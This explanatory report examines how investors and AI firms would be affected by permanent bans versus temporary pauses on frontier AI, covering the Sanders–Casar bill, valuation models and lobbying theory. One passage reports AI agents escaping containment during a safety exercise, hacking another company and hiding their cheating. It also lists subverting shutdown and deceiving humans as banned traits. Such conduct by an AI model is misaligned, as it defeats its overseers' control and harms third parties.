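# Industry and investor opposition to permanent versus temporary limits on frontier AI

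## What separates a permanent ban from a pause, and whose business would each affect?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train them. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) describes it as a step beyond "artificial general intelligence", AI that would equal human reasoning, and calls both theoretical.

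Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed limits on frontier AI, superintelligence, or both. Headlines tend to call all these proposals bans or pauses, but the texts vary much more than the headlines do, and their wording affects which companies would lose money.

### Four kinds of limit

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities improve while development continues. A government might cap how much computing power a company adds from one model to the next, or require a minimum interval between models. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has called for this kind of limit.

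A pause stops development of more capable models until a set date or until rules are in place. Developers could usually keep selling their existing models.

A conditional prohibition lasts until a stated condition is met, such as scientists agreeing that the technology is safe. If a pause lasts only until a legislature writes promised rules, the legislature can end it by writing them, but no one can set a date for scientific agreement. A conditional prohibition might therefore last two years or forever, which leaves investors without an end date to plan around.

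A permanent ban has no end date and no condition that would lift it. A later legislature could repeal it, but companies would have to win that vote. A pause with a fixed end date expires without a vote.

Limits on frontier AI differ in what they stop and whom they bind, as well as in how long they last. A law might stop the training of models above a certain size, the creation of systems with certain abilities, the sale of finished products, or even construction work. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would ban the building of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers. A developer could keep training models in the data centres it already uses, but a company whose whole business is opening new ones would have to stop.

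A shorter limit can cost companies more than a longer one. A permanent ban on a system that nobody has built would leave every current product on sale, while a one-year halt to all large training runs would affect every developer's next model.

### The appeals of 2023 and 2025

The best-known request for a pause dates from March 2023. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). They asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) reproduced the key passage in a draft of the data centre bill. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and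 to include all key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on a pause quickly.

The proposed pause would have lasted only six months, but it would have covered any model stronger than one already on sale, whatever its purpose. The laboratories largely ignored the request, as Axios recalled in *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*.

That article concerned a second appeal from the same organiser, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which had more than 800 signatures when Axios reported on it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence,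 lasting until most scientists reach a consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

The signatories call for a prohibition that could be lifted only if two conditions were both met. Axios called it a pause, which suggests an end date that the signatories never offered. Many other reports called it a ban, which leaves out the conditions for lifting it.

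The 2025 appeal was much narrower in scope than the 2023 letter. A company could train a model far stronger than GPT-4 and still comply, provided the model did not outperform all humans. The signatories did not specify who would certify the consensus, or when work on an ordinary frontier model becomes work on superintelligence. Developers have most reason to worry about the second omission, because those that aim for superintelligence approach it by training successively stronger general models. A prohibition on only the last step would leave most of their business unaffected, while a prohibition on the whole process would amount to an open-ended halt.

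### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause, which cover different things.

The ban prohibits anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, but the sponsors' definition of that term appears to have shifted during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the later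 bill text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The later wording leaves developers more room, since they already market their models as able to do skilled professional work and a ban on systems that merely match humans could cover products close to those now on sale.

The sponsors added a separate test, under which a system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it performs on other tasks. The first summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example.

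It is less clear how far the ban reaches below these thresholds. Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is much less strict than prohibiting it. The sponsors' announcement is unclear on the same point. Their first summary had a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which implies that a developer could fix a model and keep it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, released the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, listed systems with that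 ability among those the bill would ban.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. Reason is a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose regulation, but its objection has some support. When Sanders announced the bill, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the models tried to hide their cheating, which looks a lot like deceiving humans. The "permanent ban on superintelligence" would therefore remove some existing models from the market if read broadly, but would stop only a product that no company yet sells if read narrowly.

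The pause is defined more mechanically, by training compute. It would start at once and apply to systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations. By common outside estimates, GPT-4 took about twice that amount, so the bill's threshold is near the one in the 2023 letter. Three and a half years after the letter, that threshold is well below the frontier. Casar stressed that other AI systems could continue, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

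The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It is therefore temporary but has no fixed end date, and it would last longer if Congress were slow to fund the department or the Senate were slow to confirm its leaders. After the pause, a firm would need a charter from the department to develop or market advanced systems. It would also have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

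Individuals who violate or try to circumvent either the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

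The bill would bind only those subject to US law. Its sponsors would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not other countries acted. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

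*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, gave the bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, where lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who said he was not speaking for his employer. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in early December and repeated his call for both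 a pause and a ban.

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks to ban superintelligent AI.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

The White House has given the word a different meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" in their correspondence, reports and websites. Giella quotes the order's definition, which is the one US law already gives for artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This covers even an ordinary spam filter. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now, but Trump gave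 his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old name, and Representative Ted Lieu of California predicts that Congress will too, except for models near or at the "high bar" of superintelligence. The two meanings are easy to confuse. On 22 September Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", meaning the race with China over AI in general. The next day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, meaning something far rarer. A voter or shareholder who applies the White House's definition to the bill's title will think it bans the entire industry.

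### The businesses involved

Five groups of businesses have money at risk in these proposals. They sell different things, largely to one another.

| Group | Examples | What they sell | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Subscriptions to chatbots and agents; metered access to models | Consumers, businesses, governments |
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD; TSMC, which manufactures for both | Processors for training and running models | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, some developers |
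| Hyperscalers (very large cloud companies that run their own data centres) | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet; by usual count Meta, which builds mostly for its own apps | Computing power and software over the internet | Businesses, governments, developers |
| Neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, often on borrowed money) | CoreWeave, Nebius | Computing power, often under contracts of several years | Developers, hyperscalers |
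| Investors and lenders | Venture funds, sovereign wealth funds, shareholders; banks, private credit funds, bondholders | Capital, in return for shares or interest | The other four groups |

Customers pay developers, developers pay for computing power, and the owners of data centres pay chipmakers. Investors and lenders provide much of the money because they expect later models to earn more than present ones. These groups also overlap. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, runs a cloud business, designs its own chips and holds a stake in Anthropic, a competitor. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and rents it computing power, and Amazon has a similar relationship with Anthropic. When such a company takes a position on a limit, it may be speaking as a developer, a supplier of computing power or a shareholder.

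Each limit would affect these businesses differently. A pause on training would stop a developer's next model, but the developer could still sell its current ones, and its rivals would face the same restriction. Equal treatment of rivals would not protect a chipmaker, because its revenue depends on customers who keep expanding. A moratorium on new data centres would hurt chipmakers and neoclouds before it affected a developer that already had enough computing power under contract. A ban confined to superintelligence, read narrowly, would not cancel any present sales. It would reduce future profits, and the first to lose would be investors who had bought shares in the hope of those profits.

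It is unclear whether frontier AI companies would oppose a permanent ban on superintelligence much more strongly than a temporary pause. Their position may also depend on who else must stop. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Some companies might accept, or even favour, a pause that binds everyone.

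## How much of a company's value would each kind of limit remove?

A company is worth the profits investors expect it to earn, with later profits counting for less. If existing products stay on sale, a limit on frontier AI removes little of this year's profit. It mostly removes growth, so the loss in value depends on how long investors expect the limit to last and how much the company could still grow under it.

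### A simple model

Let π be the company's profit now, meaning the cash left for its owners after costs and investment. Investors require a yearly return r, the discount rate, for holding its shares. While frontier AI keeps improving, profit grows at a rate g. Each year's profit is then larger than the last by g but counts for less by r, so its worth today shrinks by r − g a year. Adding up all the years gives the standard formula for the value of a growing income, which works only if r is larger than g:

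V = π / (r − g)

A permanent ban lowers growth to h, the rate the company can manage by selling what it already has to more people. Its value becomes:

V_b = π / (r − h)

A pause also lowers growth to h, but each year there is a chance λ that the government lifts it and growth returns to g. On average the pause lasts 1/λ years. Investors who hold the company during the pause must still expect their required return. It comes from the year's profit, from slow growth in value, and from the chance that the value jumps from V_p, its level during the pause, to V:

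r V_p = π + h V_p + λ (V − V_p)

Solving for V_p gives:

V_p = (π + λV) / (r − h + λ)

Since π equals (r − h) times V_b, the value during the pause is a weighted average of V_b and V, with weights r − h and λ. Subtracting it from V shows what the pause costs:

V − V_p = (V − V_b) × (r − h) / (r − h + λ)

The pause costs a fraction (r − h)/(r − h + λ) of what the ban costs. This fraction does not depend on the growth rate g, so two investors can disagree widely about how profitable further progress would be, and therefore about the size of both losses, but still agree on the ratio of the two losses.

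Suppose a company earns 1 this year, investors require a 12% return, and profit grows by 8% a year with frontier progress and 2% without it. A pause that investors expect to last two years (λ = 0.5) would then remove one-sixth as much value as a permanent limit, and one they expect to last ten years (λ = 0.1) would remove half as much.

| Limit | Company's value | Loss | Left for shareholders if the company owes 20 |
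|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | – | 5 |
| Pause, expected to last 2 years | 22.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Narrow permanent ban, growth falls to 7.5% | 22.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Pause, expected to last 10 years | 17.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Permanent ban, growth falls to 2% | 10 | 15 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured g or h for a frontier developer, and no company can grow by 8% a year forever without outgrowing the economy. The model also assumes that a company never makes up the growth it missed. If its researchers kept working through a pause and released several improvements at the end, the pause would remove less of the company's value.

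In this model, a pause with a fixed end date lowers a company's value somewhat more than an uncertain pause of the same average length. A fixed two-year pause lowers it by 2.7, and a fixed ten-year pause by 9.5. The uncertain pause does less damage because it might end early, and an early end adds more value than an equally late one takes away.

### Debt, renewal and scope

Lenders have first claim on a company's value, so if the company in the example owes 20, its shareholders own only 5 before any limit. A two-year pause lowers the company's value by a tenth but halves the value of the shares. Any pause that investors expect to last more than five years leaves the company worth less than it owes. For shareholders, a ten-year pause would be as bad as a permanent ban, because both would wipe out the value of their shares. Lenders would much prefer the ten-year pause, because they would lose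 2.5 rather than 10. In practice, the shares would keep a little value for as long as the government might lift the limit early.

Investors' doubts about whether a pause will end matter just as much. A two-year pause with an 80% chance of renewal each time it expires has the same λ as a ten-year pause, and so costs 7.5. As investors become certain of renewal, λ approaches zero and the cost approaches 15, even if the legislature calls the measure temporary. If investors think a pause is equally likely to last two years on average or to last forever, their expected loss is 8.75, more than for a ten-year pause.

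A conditional prohibition has no predictable end, so it would leave them in roughly that position. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill raises a milder version of the problem, because investors would have to estimate λ from how quickly Congress sets up the new department.

A permanent ban, however, can cost a company little if it covers only a remote kind of system. If the ban lowers growth from 8% to 7.5%, the company loses 2.8, about as much as from the two-year pause. But growth would probably fall further if superintelligence is near. Suppose instead that growth stays at 8% until the company reaches the forbidden threshold, then drops to 2% permanently. The ban then costs 6.7 if the threshold is 20 years away and 10 if it is ten years away. The threshold would have to be more than 40 years away for this ban to cost as little as the two-year pause. Even a narrowly written ban could therefore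 cost an investor a lot if they think superintelligence is both close and very profitable, but very little if they expect the money to come from ordinary business software.

The model so far holds this year's profit fixed, which is unrealistic for companies that spend heavily on expansion. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, argued in September 2026 that hyperscalers could respond to slower progress by halting construction and using the data centres they have. Their revenue could then keep rising while capital spending fell. In the model, this saving would increase the cash left for a hyperscaler's owners as soon as the limit took effect, but a chipmaker would have no such saving. If the hyperscaler's cash rose from 1 to 2.5, neither the ban nor the pause would reduce the company's value. If it rose further,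 the company would gain from both, and more from the ban.

A limit might also reduce the risk of disaster. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told its investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A 1% annual chance of an uninsured accident that ruins the company has the same effect as adding a percentage point to the discount rate, and lowers the value in the example from 25 to 20. If a two-year pause removed that danger for good, the company would be worth 22.5 on the day the pause began, up from 20, and its shares would rise. But no one can show in advance that two years of safety work would achieve this, so investors would be taking a risk if they counted on it.

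### What OpenAI and Anthropic are worth

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO) priced at $83 a share. The price was above the range of $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed the day before the price was set. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

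The share price has since swung widely. On 24 November the shares fell 9% and traded below the offer price (Moadel, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, 2026). In early December they closed at $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). On 4 December they reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market's opening (the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026). At $114.44 a share, the company would be worth about $2.1 trillion, using the share count behind the $1.5 trillion figure. The 7.8% fall from that morning's peak was close to the 10% that a two-year pause removes in the example above.

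OpenAI is privately held, so its valuation comes from negotiations with a fairly small number of investors. In early November it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), after first seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). By 2 December it had extended the round, which is meant to raise $20 billion, at the same valuation, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by Pritchard (2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*).

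These prices already reflect whatever chance investors give to future limits. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* disagrees, describing Anthropic's IPO filing as pricing in the assumption that progress never stops. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft of that filing on 1 June 2026, weeks after raising money at a valuation of $965 billion. The essay contrasts the filing with a document from three days later, in which Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, recommended that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

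But investors could pay a high price without assuming that. If investors in the example gave the permanent ban one chance in five, they would pay 22 for the company instead of 25. They would then lose 12 if the ban passed and gain 3 if it were defeated. The loss when a law passes is therefore smaller than the full loss in the table, and it shrinks as investors come to see the law as more likely. Because the Sanders–Casar bill is considered unlikely to pass Congress, investors have probably discounted companies very little for it so far.

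The outside shareholders who would bear much of any loss do not control Anthropic. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means it must weigh its stated mission and the people its conduct affects along with shareholders' returns. So its management could in principle accept a limit that its shareholders would rather avoid.

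### Spending already promised

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public, first appeared on 26 October. A week later, the company filed an amended version with third-quarter results. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud.

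The payments average about $45 billion a year over roughly two decades. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. If revenue stopped growing there, computing commitments alone would take up about two-thirds of it. Anthropic signed those commitments expecting much higher sales.

Such commitments are much like debt when growth stops. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic also warns in the risk factors section of its filing that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Lenders could then demand early repayment, and Anthropic could lose access to computing power. This can happen to a company that runs short of cash before a pause ends, even if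 its long-run value still exceeds what it owes.

Anthropic is far from that point. Spread evenly over 20 years and discounted at 12%, its commitments come to about $330 billion today, less than a quarter of its value at the IPO. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand in October. The IPO added about $79 billion, and Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. Together, these sums would cover about five years of average payments even with no revenue, so Anthropic could survive a two-year pause without much difficulty. The example of a company that owes four-fifths of its value probably fits a heavily indebted neocloud better.

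Larger companies have promised to spend more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed over $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Adding it to Anthropic's $895 billion would presumably count some spending twice, since part of what Google has promised to build is likely to serve Anthropic. If Anthropic could not pay, Google would lose a customer and, as a shareholder, part of its investment.

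The commitments also limit the saving that Luria described. A hyperscaler can decline to order another data centre, but it must keep paying for a building it has leased for 30 years. The five companies' savings in a halt would depend on how much of the $3 trillion they could cancel or postpone. The total does not show this, and the contracts are mostly private.

### What today's models could be worth

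All these losses depend on how much of a developer's value would remain if it could never release a stronger model. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. Without the adjustments, Anthropic lost $567 million, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice and at high prices. The test assumes that Anthropic could eventually keep 30% of its revenue as profit, a much better result than any it has reported. At the example's discount rate of 12% and growth of 2%, each dollar of yearly profit is then worth $10.

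| Yearly revenue that today's models could support | Company's value if it could never release a stronger model | Loss from the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation | Loss from a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (third-quarter pace) | $0.2 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| $270 billion (four times as much) | $0.8 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| $500 billion (about seven times as much) | $1.5 trillion | none | none |

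On present revenue alone, Anthropic would be worth about a seventh of its IPO valuation, or a tenth of its value at the 4 December share price. The rest of its value depends on expected growth. That growth could come from existing models, which many businesses have barely begun to use. If today's models could eventually bring in $500 billion a year, a ban on stronger ones would not reduce the IPO valuation. To support the December valuation, they would need to bring in nearly $700 billion a year. The table's figures assume that this growth is immediate. Because it would take years, the revenue needed would be higher.

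Anthropic's recent sales give some support to the more optimistic rows. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. Existing customers, as a group, were paying about nine times as much as they had a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%).

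No one can tell from this record how much growth would continue without progress, because Anthropic released a succession of stronger models over the same period. It is unclear how much of the extra spending came from businesses finding new uses for AI and how much from the AI getting better. Third-quarter results hint that quality matters a good deal. Revenue grew by 47% over the second quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's own standards. He attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. That is evidence about the effect of falling behind a rival, though, and a pause that bound every developer would stop the rival too, so customers dissatisfied with Claude would have nothing newer to switch to.

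Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence, Mills reports. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in its amended filing that it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

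If the Sanders–Casar bill's provisions on self-modifying systems covered AI-driven research, this supposedly narrow ban could take away Anthropic's planned method of growth years before any model became superintelligent.

The filing contains less information about what a legal limit would cost. Nolan reports that Anthropic's political risk factors include its dispute with the Pentagon and possible nationalisation. Mills's summary of the financial and technical risk factors does not mention a law that would halt development. The Pentagon dispute is the closest available test of how government restrictions affect Anthropic's sales. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War later named it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that this could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.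 Its third-quarter revenue was nevertheless about twelve times that of a year earlier. But the government had cut off one group of buyers without restricting what the company could train, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of a pause.

It is even harder to say how much of the valuation depends on superintelligence in particular. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI would change every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet did (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Models well short of superintelligence might be enough for that if they did most office work as well as a competent professional. An investor who expects only such models could lose almost nothing from a narrow ban.

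Another investor might have bought the same shares believing that Anthropic had a 1-in-20 chance of reaching superintelligence and being worth $20 trillion in today's money. That chance would account for $1 trillion of the $1.5 trillion, and a narrow ban would remove that $1 trillion. Both investors would have paid $83 a share. No security pays out only if superintelligence arrives, so nobody can work out from market prices how many shareholders hold each view.

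## Does a larger or longer loss lead to more lobbying?

A company that would lose money from a law can accept the loss, change its business, or lobby to stop or soften it. In the earlier example, a permanent ban cost a company 15 and a two-year pause cost it 2.5. If companies spend on lobbying in proportion to what they could lose, they should spend about six times as much against the ban as against the pause. Theories of lobbying mostly support the prediction that companies would spend more against the ban, but under some conditions they predict equal or greater spending against the pause.

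### Who organises against a limit

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, called the state "a potential resource or threat to every industry". He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, such as licences that keep new competitors out, and that burdensome rules are exceptions. Most limits on frontier AI would be exceptions, but the same political incentives apply. Political parties need votes and money, and industries can supply both. Most voters have little reason to study any one policy, because it affects them only slightly. Stigler wrote that a legislator who refuses ten large industries can expect all ten to work for the election of someone more agreeable.

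However, people who share a large loss may not campaign together against it. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry on the theory Olson set out in a 1965 book, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer would get the higher price whether or not he had paid dues to the organisation campaigning for it, and one farmer's dues would hardly affect the outcome. A self-interested farmer therefore pays nothing and hopes that others will, which economists call free riding.

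Olson saw two ways around the problem. A large group can attach private rewards or penalties to membership, as trade unions do when they make membership a condition of a job. A small group may not need these, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. If ten equal companies share a benefit, each gets a tenth of whatever its own lobbying achieves, which may be enough to make lobbying worthwhile, whereas each of a million people would get only a millionth. AI companies are few and large, while a limit is meant to protect everyone else, so on Olson's theory the companies have an advantage in organising against any limit, permanent or temporary.

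In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale define existential politics as conflict in which something of central importance to its owner could disappear entirely. A coal company facing the end of coal is in this position, unlike a worker facing a pay cut. Owners have the most reason to fight limits when they cannot sell their assets or convert them to another use without a large loss. An investment fund can sell its oil shares quickly, but Saudi Arabia could hardly leave the oil business without losing much of the value of its reserves.

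A permanent limit need not threaten an AI company's survival. On this theory, if a ten-year pause would wipe out a heavily indebted company's shareholders, that company would fight the pause harder than a developer would fight a permanent ban that left all its products on sale.

### A contest over a law

Economists often study lobbying as a contest in which each side spends money to raise its chance of winning. Gordon Tullock proposed the standard version in 1980. Suppose companies spend x to defeat a limit and its advocates spend y to pass it. The companies' chance of winning is their share of all the money spent:

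chance = x / (x + y)

Let A be the companies' stake and B the value that advocates place on passing the limit. The companies choose x to make A × x/(x + y) − x as large as possible. One more dollar raises their chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so they stop spending when that increase, multiplied by A, is worth exactly a dollar. The advocates do the same with B:

A y / (x + y)² = 1 and B x / (x + y)² = 1

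Dividing one equation by the other shows that each side spends in proportion to its stake: y/x = B/A. Putting this back into the first equation gives the companies' spending and their chance of winning:

x = A²B / (A + B)²

chance = A / (A + B)

The table uses the stakes from the earlier example and assumes that advocates value either limit at 5.

| Limit | Companies' stake | Companies spend | Advocates spend | Chance that companies defeat it |
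|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 15 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 75% |
| Two-year pause | 2.5 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 33% |

The companies spend five times as much against the ban and are more than twice as likely to defeat it. The advocates spend slightly less on the ban because they face a stronger opponent. Nti (1999) proved a general version of this result in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*. If the larger stake grows, the side that holds it spends more and its opponent spends less, but if the smaller stake grows, both sides spend more.

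As the companies' stake grows, their spending soon stops rising in proportion. If the stake doubled from 15 to 30, they would spend only about 30% more, and with B at 5 they would never spend more than 5, however much they could lose. They are already likely to win, so spending more would improve their chances only a little.

Advocates who fear that superintelligence could kill everyone would probably pay more for a permanent ban than for a two-year pause. If the advocates' stake in the ban were also six times as large, at 30, the companies would spend 3.3 fighting it. That is still more than they would spend against the pause, but their chance of winning would be the same, one in three.

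The model makes other assumptions that often fail in real politics. It assumes that each side acts as a single player, knows both stakes, has enough money and spends it once, at the same time as its opponent. It also assumes that neither side minds risk and that a dollar has the same effect whoever spends it. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examines contests in which one side is both more effective and more motivated. If a dollar from the companies counted for two from the advocates, perhaps because the companies had better access to legislators, the companies would spend 1.8 against the ban and 0.63 against the pause. That is less than they would spend with equal access on the ban, which they were likely to defeat anyway, but more on the pause. The economist Hirshleifer showed that several results also change significantly if success depends on the difference between the two sides' spending instead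 of the ratio.

### What studies of lobbying have found

Stigler tested his theory early on with the truck weight limits that every American state had in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned them, where roads were better, and where rail journeys were longer, since trucks took less business from the railways on long hauls. One would expect this pattern from a contest between farmers and railways, although Stigler measured the resulting rules, not what either side spent.

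*Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records* (Meng, 2013) measured both companies' financial stakes in the Waxman–Markey bill and their lobbying. The bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009, but the Senate dropped its version in July 2010. During that time, people could bet on the online exchange Intrade that a cap-and-trade law would pass by the end of 2010. Meng treated the price of the bet as the market's estimate of the law's chances and compared its daily changes with changes in share prices. He estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of listed US companies by $150 billion. Elsewhere, he puts the loss at roughly 1% of their total market value.

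Meng then compared these estimates with what companies had spent on lobbying over the bill. Spending strongly predicted the size of a company's gain or loss, but he did not treat it as evidence of whether the company would gain or lose. So heavy lobbying over an AI pause would show that a company had a lot at stake, but the company might support the pause.

Companies may also lobby for better terms. The Waxman–Markey bill promised free permits to manufacturing sectors whose energy costs were at least 5% of output. Meng found that the bill's effect on share prices would have been about 6% better for companies just above this cut-off than for those just below it. A company could therefore have good reason to lobby over that clause even if it expected the bill to pass.

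Large companies tend to have both more to lose and bigger lobbying budgets, which could explain part of the link Meng found. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, allowed for this by dividing each company's lobbying by its assets. They used the federal lobbying reports of US-listed companies from 2001 to 2025. They inferred each company's side from political donations, because the reports rarely show it. If a company's executives gave at least three-quarters of their donated money to Republicans, they counted the company's climate lobbying as opposition to climate policy. If the executives' donations were missing or mixed, they used the donations of the company's lobbyists instead.

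Relative to their size, companies with more carbon-intensive businesses spent more on lobbying against climate policy, and those with more green innovation spent more on lobbying for it. Within the electricity industry, companies that depended on coal and gas also lobbied more against climate policy, while those that relied heavily on nuclear power lobbied more for it.

The donations are a rough guide to a company's position. Leippold and colleagues used a language model to read the descriptions in the climate-related reports. The model could not identify a clear position in more than 76% of them, but where it could, the donations generally matched that position. Earlier research that they cite found that lobbying first falls and then rises with a company's emissions. Like Meng's results, this suggests that both likely winners and likely losers lobby.

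Both studies support a link between the size of the stakes and the amount of lobbying, but neither compares a permanent rule with a temporary one. The claim that a permanent limit leads to more lobbying therefore depends on permanence making the loss larger, which is true only if the limit covers something valuable.

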